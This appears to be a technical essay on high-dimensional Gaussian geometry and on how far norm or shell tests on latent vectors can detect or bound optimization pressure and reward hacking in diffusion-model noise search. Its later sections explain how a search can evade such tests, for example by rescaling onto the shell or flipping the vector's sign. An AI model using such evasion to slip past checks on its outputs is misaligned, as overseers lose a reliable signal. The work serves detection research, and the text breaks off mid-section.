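# What High-Dimensional Geometry Implies for Detecting and Bounding Optimization Pressure in Latent Spaces

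## Latent spaces, optimization pressure and the Gaussian shell

A latent vector is a list of numbers inside an AI model from which the model produces or scores an output, such as an image, a molecule or a passage of text. The set of all such lists of length d is the model's latent space, and d is its dimension. A common way to steer a model without retraining it is to search this space, adjusting the latent vector until the output scores well on a chosen measure. Sometimes the score rises while the output gets no better, or even gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

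Many models sample their latent vectors from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Once the dimension d reaches the hundreds, almost all of these vectors have nearly the same length, so they lie in a thin shell around the origin. A search can easily push a vector off that shell, to places random sampling would almost never reach. Checking a vector's length might therefore reveal reward hacking, and keeping the vector on the shell might limit reward hacking. Whether either method works depends on how much optimization can happen before the vector looks unusual. Answering that requires a unit for measuring optimization as well as a description of the shell.

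### From noise to image

A diffusion image generator uses a neural network trained to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, a program fills an array with independent random draws from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The network then removes noise from the array in small steps, often about 50, until a picture remains. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) treat this whole procedure as a single function M, which turns a noise vector z into the picture M(z). In some versions, the starting noise alone determines the picture. Others add fresh noise at every step, so z must also contain that noise, which makes it roughly 50 times longer in a 50-step run.

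In this example, z is the latent vector and M is the decoder, the part of a model that turns a latent vector into an output. "Decoder" here covers everything between the noise and the finished picture. In systems such as Stable Diffusion, the word also names a smaller component that only expands a compressed picture into pixels. The base distribution is the distribution of latent vectors before any optimization. For diffusion models it is the standard Gaussian N(0, I), whose d coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Decoding random draws from it also gives a base distribution over pictures.

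These spaces are large. Stable Video Diffusion, a widely used video generator, represents a frame of H by W pixels with 4 × H/8 × W/8 numbers, so a frame of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 65,536. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) optimizes the noise of video models that predict what the cameras of a robot or a car will see next, to find rare but plausible mishaps that random sampling could easily miss, such as a robot spilling coffee beans. The noise vectors have about 50,000 coordinates for the robot and about a million for the car.

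Tang and colleagues give a small example of how such a search goes wrong. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a "black duck" and then adjusted the noise to make the picture brighter, with brightness measured as the average of all pixel values. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, each a small move in the direction that raises brightness fastest, the duck had turned white. The search increased brightness, which is the proxy reward, but reduced the true value that the proxy should stand for, presumably a well-lit picture of a black duck.

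### Optimization pressure in nats

The number of gradient steps is a poor gauge of how far a search has gone, since steps differ in size and some methods take no steps at all. A better gauge is how improbable the result would be without any search. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference, finding the share of the space that is at least as good as the outcome achieved, and taking the logarithm of one over that share. With a reward r and a base distribution p, the optimization pressure behind an outcome x is

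−log P( r(X) ≥ r(x) ), where X is a random draw from p.

Yudkowsky used logarithms to base two, which give bits. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability. A bit is about 0.69 nats. If only one random picture in a thousand is at least as bright as the one the search found, the optimization pressure behind that picture is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

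This definition uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't measure how much better one is than the next. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a blog post that reviews several such measures, counts this as a defect because the second-best of three outcomes scores the same whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The definition also ignores effort, so a result that takes one button press can score the same as one that takes a week of computing.

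Chance alone also produces some pressure. If no outcomes tie, a random draw reaches k nats or more with probability e⁻ᵏ, and the average over random draws is exactly 1 nat. So a small reading is no sign of a search. A large reading is better evidence, but its strength also depends on what an optimizer would have achieved. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that if every optimizer under consideration would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against optimization, even though chance reaches 10 bits only once in 1,024 tries. This objection seems right, and it is also a common criticism of p-values.

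So much for single outcomes. A search that starts from many different random vectors produces a whole distribution of results, q, and the usual measure of its distance from the base distribution p is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(q‖p) = the average of log( q(x)/p(x) ) over draws x from q.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it is also measured in nats. The two definitions agree when a filter keeps only the best-scoring share a of random draws. The density inside the surviving region rises by a factor of 1/a, so the KL divergence is −log a, which is also the pressure behind the worst surviving outcome. The definitions differ when a search is very repetitive. If every starting vector ends at the same point, the KL divergence is infinite, because a single point has probability zero under a Gaussian, but the pressure behind that outcome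 may be modest.

KL divergence is convenient for latent spaces because passing two distributions through the same decoder can never increase the divergence between them (the data-processing inequality). A search therefore shifts the distribution of pictures by at most as many nats as it shifts the distribution of latent vectors.

#### The best of n draws

The simplest optimizer draws n samples from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence of the kept sample's distribution from the base distribution has an exact formula, so this method is a useful reference point for other optimizers.

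Replace each sample's reward by its rank u, the share of the base distribution that scores lower. If the reward has no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random draw. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ where the base density is 1. Selection looks at nothing but the rank, so the KL divergence between outputs is the one between ranks:

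KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n−1) · (average of log u).

Under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ the average of log u is −1/n. This leaves

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats. It is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 12.8 nats for n = 1,000,000. Once n is large, multiplying it by ten adds about 2.3 nats. The value is less than log n because the best of a thousand draws lands in the top thousandth of the base distribution only about 63% of the time.

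Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives the same formula by another route. Mroueh proves that it is exact for infinitely many possible outputs, when the reward gives each output its own score and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. With finitely many outputs, or with a reward that only satisfies a weaker condition, the formula is an upper bound, though most earlier work on language models treated it as exact. In the extreme case where the reward gives every output the same score, the "best" of a thousand draws is a random draw, so the true KL divergence is zero.

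Mroueh's proof rewrites rewards in terms of an exponential random variable, −log(1−u), which is Yudkowsky's measure in nats. Its average for the best of n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 1,000, this average is 7.5 nats, while the KL divergence is 5.9. Both are correct, but anyone who compares pressures across papers has to know which one each paper uses.

#### What the zero point is

Both measures depend on the base distribution, which the mathematics doesn't determine. One reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that "figuring out the 'default' distribution is the entire problem", and gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Getting the same taco could therefore count as a lot of optimization or hardly any, depending on the default chosen.

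The base distribution is still partly a choice in latent spaces, though it seems less arbitrary there than in most settings because the decoder's designers trained it on N(0, I). A white duck is rare among pictures for the prompt "black duck" but ordinary among pictures of ducks. And if a company retrains a generator to favour bright pictures and then uses the retrained generator as the base distribution, the measured optimization pressure will include none of the pressure from retraining.

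### The Gaussian shell

The norm ‖z‖ of a vector z is its Euclidean length, and ‖z‖² is the sum of its squared coordinates. If z is drawn from N(0, I) in d dimensions, each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2. The coordinates are independent, so the variances add, as do the means, and ‖z‖² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d).

When ‖z‖ is near √d, a change of s in ‖z‖² changes ‖z‖ by about s/(2√d). A standard deviation of √(2d) in the squared norm therefore becomes about √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or roughly 0.7, in the norm. As d grows, the typical norm grows like √d, but its standard deviation stays near 0.7. Seo and colleagues show that the exact standard deviation tends to 1/√2.

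| Dimension d | Typical norm √d | Standard deviation of squared norm | Standard deviation of norm | The same, as a share of √d | Chance of a draw closer to the origin than half of √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.66 | 46% | 22% |
| 128 | 11.3 | 16 | 0.71 | 6.2% | below 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 512 | 22.6 | 32 | 0.71 | 3.1% | below 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 65,536 | 256 | 362 | 0.71 | 0.28% | below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰ |

In two dimensions, Gaussian samples form no distinct shell, and a sample near the centre is unremarkable. By 512 dimensions, the samples concentrate in a shell that is thin relative to its radius, and practically none fall near the centre.

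The formal statement is the Gaussian annulus theorem. In one common version, for any ε between 0 and √d,

P( |‖z‖ − √d| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−ε²/16).

At ε = 10 the right-hand side is 0.4%. The constant 16 makes the bound loose. Below ε = 3.3 the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information, although nearly all draws have a norm within 3 of √d. Seo and colleagues prove a sharper version for the squared norm. At d = 65,536, their bound implies that ‖z‖²/d is within 1.8% of 1 for at least 99% of draws.

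#### Why the densest point is empty

The density of N(0, I) is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it is highest at the origin. Samples still concentrate in the shell because probability is density times volume, and in high dimensions there is almost no volume near the origin.

For d = 512, halving the radius from its typical value of 22.6 raises the density by a factor of e¹⁹² but shrinks the enclosed volume by a factor of 2⁵¹², or about e³⁵⁵. The loss of volume outweighs the gain in density by a factor of e¹⁶³, or roughly 10⁷¹, which gives the entry in the table. Outside the shell, density falls faster than volume grows. The two effects balance at a radius of √(d−1).

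During training, a generator's denoising network sees almost no inputs from outside the shell, so Tang and colleagues expect large approximation errors on vectors such as the all-zero vector. Seo and colleagues give an example from a driving video, in which people blur or turn into vehicles when the noise comes from a high-density region outside the shell. A penalty that only favours high density would pull latent vectors towards that region.

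#### The typical set

Information theory describes the same region through entropy. The typical set of a distribution is a region that holds nearly all of its probability, and it need not contain the densest point. For N(0, I), Seo and colleagues define it as the set of vectors whose average "surprise" per coordinate, −(1/d)·log p(z), lies within some small δ of the entropy of a single coordinate, which is ½·log(2πe), or about 1.42 nats. Putting in the Gaussian density gives

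−(1/d)·log p(z) = ½·log(2π) + ‖z‖²/(2d),

and subtracting the entropy leaves ½·(‖z‖²/d − 1). A vector therefore belongs to the typical set exactly when ‖z‖²/d is within 2δ of 1.

For a standard Gaussian, the entropy-based typical set is the shell. A typicality test checks whether a sample looks like an ordinary draw rather than whether its density is high, and the entropy version measures only the norm, a single number computed from a vector with perhaps 65,536 coordinates. Seo and colleagues point out that many other statistics of a Gaussian sample also concentrate near their expected values. For example, a vector whose coordinates are all exactly 1 has norm √d, which puts it in the middle of the shell even though a random number generator would practically never produce it.

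### Directions and smooth functions

Arguments about searches in latent space rely heavily on two more facts about Gaussian vectors. The first concerns angles. The component of z along any unit vector u fixed in advance is a single standard normal number, whatever the dimension. A latent vector of length 256 therefore typically extends only about 1 unit along u, and the cosine of the angle between z and u is of the order of 1/√d. Two independent random vectors are nearly orthogonal for the same reason. About 95% of pairs are within 5 degrees of a right angle at d = 512, and within half a degree at d = 65,536.

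If u is a direction that raises the proxy reward, a random starting vector is almost perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of length s along u adds about s² to the squared norm, which is small compared with d unless s is large. Whether a test can detect the step depends on how s² compares with √(2d), the random spread of the squared norm.

The other fact concerns functions of a Gaussian vector, such as a reward. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L for each unit of distance that z moves. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012), a monograph, proves that when L = 1 the chance of f exceeding its mean by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2). Dividing a general f by L, and applying the result to −f as well, gives the two-sided form:

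P( |f(z) − mean of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(2L²)).

The bound does not depend on the dimension, so a function of a million coordinates can still vary, over random draws, by no more than about its Lipschitz constant L. According to *Statistical mechanics of mean-field disordered systems* (2023), the standard deviation is "of the order of the Lipschitz constant". The bound cannot be much tighter, because L times the component of z along u is a linear function that is exactly normal with standard deviation L. The norm has Lipschitz constant 1, so the inequality gives another proof that the shell is thin.

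Together, the definition of pressure and the one-sided bound limit how much reward a search can gain. An outcome whose reward is t above the mean has at least t²/(2L²) nats of pressure. Equivalently, an outcome with k nats of pressure has a reward at most L·√(2k) above the mean. For a one-in-a-thousand outcome, which has 6.9 nats, the reward is at most 3.7·L above the mean.

This safeguard is strong only if L is small. Here L is the Lipschitz constant of r(M(z)), the reward of the decoded picture, and it is large if small changes in the noise can change the picture a lot. *MIRA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in text-to-image models, shows examples where tiny changes to the initial noise produce markedly different pictures for the same prompt. Tang and colleagues assume that r(M(z)) is smooth and cite some observations in support, but by "smooth" they mean that its slope changes gradually,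 which still allows the slope to be steep.

*MIRA* concludes that closeness in the noise space does not imply closeness in the distribution of images, and that rules on the noise are therefore insufficient against reward hacking. Closeness in the noise space here means the ordinary distance between two points. The data-processing inequality does carry closeness over from latent vectors to images, but that closeness is measured by the KL divergence between distributions, and two narrow distributions around neighbouring points can be very far apart in nats. The proposition therefore rules out any guarantee based on distance alone, but leaves open how much a limit on KL divergence, or a rule that the noise must look Gaussian, would achieve.

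### Two ways to hack a reward

"Reward hacking" covers at least two different failures, which Tang and colleagues separate by what happens to the output. In one, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the optimized outputs leave the base distribution altogether, and the generator would not otherwise have produced them. In the other, the reward function contains a shortcut, and the outputs score highly while remaining barely distinguishable from ordinary samples.

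Their cleanest example of out-of-distribution hacking uses a toy model. They trained a small diffusion model to produce points spread evenly over a flat ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 from the centre. Then they optimized the noise to bring the points as close as possible to (1.4, 1.4), which lies well outside the ring. The closest point on the ring is on its outer edge, at about (0.85, 0.85). After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring. The reward measured closeness to the target correctly, but the decoder failed because it turned unfamiliar noise into points that the training data did not contain.

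Tang and colleagues trace the problem to latent vectors that stray into regions where a Gaussian draw would almost never fall. They call this one critical cause, which seems the right strength for the claim. The white duck is a less clear case than the ring, because the picture may be ordinary and out of distribution only relative to the prompt. If the base distribution were the generator's whole output, the duck would look more like a shortcut in the reward, since average pixel brightness doesn't depend on what colour the duck should be. The overly saturated, high-contrast pictures that *MIRA* reports from plain reward maximization are easier to classify, because they look unnatural under any prompt.

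Out-of-distribution hacking is close to extremal Goodhart, a variant of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it. In the extremal variant, selecting for the proxy pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.

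They describe two ways this can happen. The relationship may have been only an approximation, good enough where there were data and poor elsewhere, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship may differ in the new region. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the range it was designed for. The first description fits well both a denoising network off the Gaussian shell and a learned reward model scoring pictures unlike any in its training data.

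However, extremal Goodhart does not perfectly match out-of-distribution hacking, because the proxy can take an extreme value without the output leaving the base distribution. In best-of-n sampling, for example, every candidate is drawn from the base distribution, so the winner is something the generator produces unaided, however extreme its score.

Hacking that looks ordinary has more in common with the variant that Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional. There the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error, which they consider unavoidable with any inexact proxy. Their simple model treats the error as random noise. A shortcut in a reward model is systematic and can be much larger, but the selection works in the same way. Suppose that one ordinary picture in a thousand triggers a flaw that sends its score to the top. The best of 1,000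 draws will then be such a picture about 63% of the time. That takes 5.9 nats of optimization, and every latent vector is drawn from N(0, I).

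## How much optimization a test on a latent vector can detect

How much optimization goes unnoticed depends on the reward, the test, and what the tester knows in advance. The easiest case is a linear reward, r(z) = w·z, where w is a unit vector, because it has an exact solution. One unit of this reward is one standard deviation over random draws from N(0, I). Real rewards pass through a decoder and are not linear, but a smooth reward is close to linear over short distances.

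### The shifted Gaussian

An idealized optimizer reweights the base distribution in favour of high rewards. It multiplies the density of N(0, I) by exp(a w·z), where a ≥ 0 sets the strength of the optimization, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. Completing the square in the exponent gives

−½‖z‖² + a w·z = −½‖z − a w‖² + ½a².

The right-hand side is the exponent of a Gaussian centred at a w, plus a constant that the rescaling removes, so the optimized distribution is N(a w, I). Optimization shifts the distribution a distance a along w without changing its shape, and the average reward rises from 0 to a.

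The log ratio of the new density to the old one is a w·z − ½a². Since w·z averages a under the new distribution, the KL divergence is a² − ½a² = ½a² nats. No other distribution reaches the same average reward for less. If q is any distribution with average reward a, the same log ratio gives

KL(q ‖ N(0, I)) = KL(q ‖ N(a w, I)) + ½a²,

and the first term on the right is never negative.

The squared norm changes only through the component along w, which goes from a standard normal number g to a + g. The square of a + g has mean 1 + a² and variance 2 + 4a². The other d − 1 components are unchanged, so the total has mean d + a² and variance 2d + 4a². So k nats of this kind of optimization raise the expected squared norm by only 2k in any dimension, while the random spread that makes this increase hard to detect grows like √(2d).

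### What a norm test can detect

A norm test flags latent vectors whose squared norm is unusually large. The expected squared norm rises by two standard deviations when a² = 2√(2d), which corresponds to an optimization pressure of a²/2 = √(2d) nats.

At d = 512, this pressure is 32 nats, and the sample has moved 8 standard deviations along w. Random sampling produces a reward of 8 or more about six times in 10¹⁶ draws. At d = 65,536, the size of the latent array for one large video frame, the pressure is 362 nats, and the sample has moved about 27 standard deviations.

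At d = 512, a norm test that falsely flags 5% of ordinary vectors catches only about 60% of samples optimized with 32 nats. It misses 5% of samples when the optimization reaches about 58 nats. A service that screens millions of vectors would need a much stricter threshold. With one false alarm per million, the test catches half of the samples only when the optimization reaches about 84 nats.

Best-of-n sampling stays far below these figures. With a linear reward, the best of 1,000 draws has an average reward of 3.24, and the square of that reward averages 10.6, compared with 1 for an ordinary draw. Selection doesn't change the distribution of the other components, so the expected squared norm rises by 9.6, or 0.3 standard deviations at d = 512. A norm test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 9% of the selected draws at d = 512 and 5.3% at d = 65,536. Taking the best of a million draws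 raises the expected squared norm by 0.7 standard deviations at d = 512. Best-of-n would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ draws to reach a KL divergence of 32 nats.

Gradient methods can get much further along w than best-of-n, because each step may move a long way and doesn't depend on a lucky draw. A norm test is therefore more plausible as a check on gradient search than on best-of-n.

### Why no other test does better

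A cleverer test might do better than one based on the norm. Statisticians have studied this question for decades as signal detection, with the shift as the signal and the Gaussian as the noise. Li and Neykov (2026), in *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations*, count a 1982 paper by Yuri Ingster among the first results.

The standard approach is to fix a test's false alarm rate and then find its worst-case miss rate, which is how often it misses a shift of a given length in the direction where that shift is hardest for it to detect. *A unified treatment for non-asymptotic and asymptotic approaches to minimax signal detection* (Marteau and Sapatinas, 2018) defines the minimax separation radius as the smallest length at which some test keeps this miss rate below a chosen level.

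With the direction unknown, the norm test is the best possible by this standard. Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, state the result for a shift of any fixed length, and the reason is short. Suppose that w is uniformly random. The density of the optimized vectors, averaged over w and divided by the density of N(0, I), is

Λ(z) = exp(−½a²) · (average of exp(a w·z) over w).

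This ratio depends only on the norm of z and increases with it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test between two known distributions thresholds the ratio of their densities, so here it thresholds the norm. The norm test performs equally well for every w, so a test with a better worst case over w would also have to beat it on average, which the lemma rules out.

The norm test has little power when a² is well below √(2d), and no other test on one sample does much better in the worst case over directions. So no such test can reliably detect a shift much smaller than d^(1/4) in every possible direction. This threshold is about 4.8 at d = 512 and 16 at d = 65,536.

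#### Where the fourth root comes from

A second argument gives the same rate with slightly worse constants, and it extends to cases where the tester knows something about the direction. A test's detection rate, averaged over w, can exceed its false alarm rate by at most ½√(E[Λ²] − 1), where E is the average over ordinary draws. Squaring Λ brings in two independent random directions, w and w′, and the Gaussian average works out to

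E[Λ²] = average of exp(a² w·w′).

Since w·w′ is typically of order 1/√d, the average stays close to 1 until a² is comparable to √d. A guess at the direction is almost always useless because it hardly overlaps with the true one.

*Non asymptotic minimax rates of testing in signal detection* (Baraud, 2000) makes this precise for any fixed dimension and noise level, where earlier results were asymptotic. The proof sets each coordinate of w to 1/√d or −1/√d at random. The average then equals cosh(a²/d)ᵈ, which is at most exp(a⁴/(2d)). For a false alarm rate and a miss rate of 5% each, this implies that a² must be at least √(2.9d). At d = 512, the bound on a²/2 is 19 nats, while the norm test needs 58. Since the norm test is optimal, the gap exists because the proof's bound is loose.

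The bound also limits how much evidence one sample carries. The average log-likelihood ratio in favour of optimization is at most log E[Λ²], which is at most a⁴/(2d). At the two-standard-deviation limit, a⁴ equals 8d, so the average is at most 4 nats in any dimension. At this limit with d = 65,536, an optimized sample gives an observer who knows w 362 nats of evidence on average, compared with at most 4 for an observer who doesn't.

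### What the tester can gain from knowing more

The fourth-root limit applies when w could point anywhere. *On the geometry of Gaussian Mean Shift Detection* (Abdalla, Paouris and Vershynin, 2026) extends the analysis to an arbitrary set of possible directions. It defines a number κ that measures the overlap between two directions drawn independently from the set, using the distribution that makes this overlap smallest. It proves that detection requires a shift of at least the order of 1/√κ. When every direction is possible, κ is about 1/√d, which gives the fourth-root limit. The limit is a constant if only one direction is possible, because the overlap is then always 1. The bound is tight up to a constant factor under certain regularity conditions, but a full description of κ in terms of the set's geometry remains an open problem.

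The table applies the two-standard-deviation criterion to several cases. For comparison, best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats.

| What the tester has | Nats per sample at the limit | d = 512 | d = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, direction unknown | √(2d) | 32 | 362 |
| One sample, shift in a known 10-dimensional subspace | √20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| One sample, direction known | 2 | 2 | 2 |
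| 100 samples with the same shift | √(2d)/100 | 0.32 | 3.6 |
| 100 samples, each shifted in its own direction | √(2d/100) | 3.2 | 36 |

#### Knowing the direction

A tester who knows the reward direction w can look at w·z alone, which has mean 0 for ordinary vectors and mean a for optimized ones, regardless of dimension. A shift of a = 3.3 is enough to keep false alarms and misses to 5% each. That shift amounts to 5.4 nats of optimization, compared with the 58 nats the norm test needs at d = 512. The test almost always flags the best of 1,000 draws, because it misses only if all 1,000 have rewards below 1.64.

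With a linear reward, though, w·z is the reward itself, so the directional test only checks whether the score is high. The test can show that someone optimized this reward, but we can't tell from the latent vector alone whether the true value increased as much.

A shortlist of directions is nearly as good as knowing the exact one. A tester with 1,000 candidate rewards can test each at a false alarm rate of 0.005%, which keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. The tests then miss a shift of about 5.5 standard deviations (15 nats) along any one candidate only 5% of the time. The required shift grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so testing many candidate rewards is still much better than having no candidates.

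#### Subspaces and sparse shifts

If the shift lies in a known subspace of dimension k, the tester can apply the norm test to only the part of the vector in that subspace. The smallest detectable shift then scales as k^(1/4), and Baraud's lower bound applies to any such subspace. For example, a search might alter only one patch of an image generator's noise array. If the tester knows which patch and it contains 256 numbers, the detection limit falls from 362 nats to about 23.

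Sometimes the tester knows that only a few coordinates moved but not which ones. *Minimax estimation of functionals in sparse vector model with correlated observations* (Wang, Yang and Tsybakov, 2024) gives the sharp rate for this case, crediting it to Collier, Comminges and Tsybakov. To be detectable, a shift in s coordinates must have a squared size of order s·log(1 + d/s²) when s is at most √d, and of order √d when s is larger. At d = 65,536 and s = 10, this is about 65 instead of √d = 256, ignoring constant factors. Knowing which ten coordinates moved would lower it to √10, or about 3.

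A test that exploits sparsity counts the coordinates that are too large, whereas the norm test sums the squares of all of them. Sparsity stops helping once more than about √d coordinates move, which is 256 of the 65,536. Whether a change is sparse also depends on the choice of axes. A reward computed from a whole picture will usually have a gradient spread over much of the noise array, so sparse changes are probably the exception for image generators.

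#### Pooling samples

Suppose m samples all have the same shift a w. Their sum divided by √m is a single vector from N(√m·a w, I), so the shift grows by a factor of √m while the noise is unchanged. The limit becomes d^(1/4)/√m. About six best-of-1,000 winners would be enough for a two-standard-deviation rise at d = 512, and about 70 at d = 65,536.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2022), in *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple*, give a test that achieves this rate and is more robust than a test on the norm. It splits the samples into two equal batches, averages each batch, and takes the inner product of the averages. If there is no shift, the averages are independent noise, so their inner product is close to zero. If there is a shift, the mean of the inner product is the squared length of the shift.

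The guarantee holds even if the optimized samples have a different covariance from the ordinary ones. This matters because a search often narrows the distribution as well as moving it, and the loss of spread could cancel the rise in the norm. The guarantee also holds when the covariance is very large, because the inner product then varies so widely that it is rarely near zero.

Pooling helps much less if each sample has its own shift. The tester can join the m vectors into one vector of length dm, whose squared shift is m·a². The norm test needs m·a² to be of the order of √(dm), so the detection limit per sample is (d/m)^(1/4). This rate is also optimal by Baraud's argument, because the random-sign construction gives each of the m pieces a shift of the same length. Detecting best-of-1,000 in this case takes about 44 samples at d = 512 and about 5,700 at d = 65,536.

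The generator determines which of the two cases applies. The direction in the noise that makes a picture brighter probably varies with the prompt and the starting noise. If so, even a search that always optimizes the same reward is closer to the case of separate shifts.

#### Detecting a shift without locating it

An alarm from a norm test reveals little about what someone optimized. Aimoldin and colleagues study the gap between detecting a shift and finding its direction in a different setting, where an engineer wants to remove an unwanted shift between two data sources. Detecting the shift requires its squared size, in units of the noise, to be well above √d, while finding its direction requires a squared size of order d. In their example with d = 256 and a squared shift of 128, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the shift with probability 0.999, but the best linear correction that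 deletes a single direction leaves about two thirds of the squared shift.

For a single latent vector, the best guess at w is the direction of the vector itself. The squared cosine between this guess and w is about a²/(d + a²). This value is 11% for d = 512 and 1.1% for d = 65,536 at the two-standard-deviation limit.

### What the linear model leaves out

All these limits assume that the base distribution is exactly N(0, I), the reward is linear, and the optimizer adds a shift that does not depend on the test.

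For a general smooth reward r, let the optimizer multiply the density by exp(b·r(z)), where b is again a strength. Integration by parts then gives

expected squared norm = d + b · (average of z·∇r(z) over the optimized vectors),

where ∇r is the gradient of the reward. With a linear reward and b = a, the last term is a², as before. In general the expected norm responds only to the part of the gradient that points directly away from the origin.

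How much optimization a norm test can detect depends on the reward. If the reward is the squared norm, the optimizer spreads the samples outwards, and about 2 nats raise the norm by two standard deviations in any high dimension. If the reward depends only on the direction of z, then z·∇r is zero everywhere. Optimization leaves the distribution of the norm unchanged, because a Gaussian vector's length is independent of its direction, so a norm test has no power however many nats the optimizer uses. The √(2d) nats needed under a linear reward fall between these cases, but a reward on decoded pictures may not behave like a linear one.

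An optimizer that anticipates the test can hide much larger changes. In *Can we spot a fake?*, Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin (2024) let an adversary see the random vector z before choosing what to add to it. They prove that the adversary can hide a change of length up to about 2√d, but nothing much longer. This limit is 45 at d = 512 and 512 at d = 65,536, compared with fourth-root limits of 4.8 and 16. The adversary can reach it by replacing z with −z, which moves the vector by twice its length but can't be detected because −z has exactly the same distribution as z.

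Such a long move does not imply much optimization when the move can depend on the starting vector. An adversary who flips z only when the reward w·z is negative gains an average reward of 0.8 using log 2, or 0.69 nats, of optimization.

Restricting the adversary's moves can make them much easier to detect. *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection* (Huang, 2026) considers an adversary who must move every coordinate by exactly r, up or down. Any such move flips the sign of the sum of cos(πzⱼ/r) over all coordinates j. For ordinary draws, this sum is almost always positive once r is large enough. At d = 65,536, an r just above 1 is enough to keep both error rates to 10%. The move then has a Euclidean length of about 260, roughly half the distance an unrestricted adversary can move undetected. The test works only if the tester knows r.

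Any search with a linear reward can evade the norm test more simply by adding a·w to z and then shrinking the result to z's original length. At d = 512 and a = 8, the shrinking lowers the average reward only from 8 to about 7.5, and the norm test then does no better than chance. If the tester has no information about the direction of w, no other test on a single vector does better than chance either. The rescaled vector has the same length as an ordinary draw, and when w is uniformly random, the vector's direction is uniform whatever its length, so its distribution is exactly N(0, I).

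Pooling still detects rescaled vectors that share a direction, because their average still points along w. If each vector has an independent random direction, the vectors are jointly indistinguishable from ordinary draws, however many are pooled. Since the norm no longer provides any evidence, how much reward a search can gain while staying on the shell depends on the reward itself.

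## What a norm or shell constraint still allows

Suppose the reward is again linear, r(z) = w·z with w a unit vector, and every latent vector the search returns has length exactly √d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·z is at most ‖w‖·‖z‖ = √d, and only the vector √d·w reaches this maximum. That vector lies in the middle of the shell, so a norm test would not flag it. Its reward is 22.6 standard deviations above the mean for random draws at d = 512, and 256 at d = 65,536. The best of 1,000 random draws is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

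In the simplest case, all entries of w are equal, so the reward is the sum of the coordinates divided by √d. The best point on the shell is then the all-ones vector. This vector is unusual only in that its coordinates are all equal. A value of 1 is ordinary for any one coordinate, since about a third of standard normal draws are further than 1 from zero.

Gaussian vectors have norms close to √d, but a vector with that norm need not look like a Gaussian sample. The all-ones vector, for example, has norm exactly √d. *Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026) is therefore wrong to argue that pulling a vector's norm towards √d makes the vector follow the Gaussian distribution. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026), which describes a search on the sphere itself, more carefully observes that Gaussian density depends only on the radius, so no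 direction is more likely than any other. By that standard, √d·w is as likely as any other single point on the shell. But optimization pressure depends on the share of outcomes that are at least as good, and no other point on the shell is as good as √d·w.

### Rewards that are not linear

An ordinary draw is about √(2d) away from √d·w, and a reward computed from decoded pictures may not stay linear over such a distance. The shell still limits any reward with Lipschitz constant L. Let p be the best point on the shell. The points within 90 degrees of p make up half of the shell, and the points whose reward is at or below the median make up at least half, so the two sets must meet. A point 90 degrees from p is √(2d) away in a straight line. Therefore

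highest reward on the shell ≤ median reward + L·√(2d).

A reward that measures closeness to a chosen point on the shell reaches this limit, and a reward that depends only on the norm gains nothing. The shell does limit the gain, but the limit is very high. It is 32·L at d = 512 and 362·L at d = 65,536, while the reward of random draws varies by no more than about L in any dimension.

Many searches replace the exact constraint with a penalty on unusual norms. *ORIGEN* (2025) points out that the reward and the penalty then act as a single combined reward, and that climbing it does not directly prevent large departures from the original latent distribution. With a linear reward the end point has a simple formula. If the search maximizes b·(w·z) plus the log density of the norm, where b is the weight on the reward, it ends at a multiple of w with length

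½·(b + √(b² + 4(d−1))).

At d = 512 and b = 1, this length is 23.1. A heavier penalty brings it closer to √(d−1), which is 22.6. The direction is always w, because the penalty only pushes inwards or outwards.

### How much pressure fits on the shell

A reward on the shell can still be measured in standard deviations. *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry* (Kavruk, 2010) states that the distribution of one coordinate of a uniformly random point on the sphere of radius √n approaches a standard normal as n grows. By symmetry, the same holds for the component along any fixed w.

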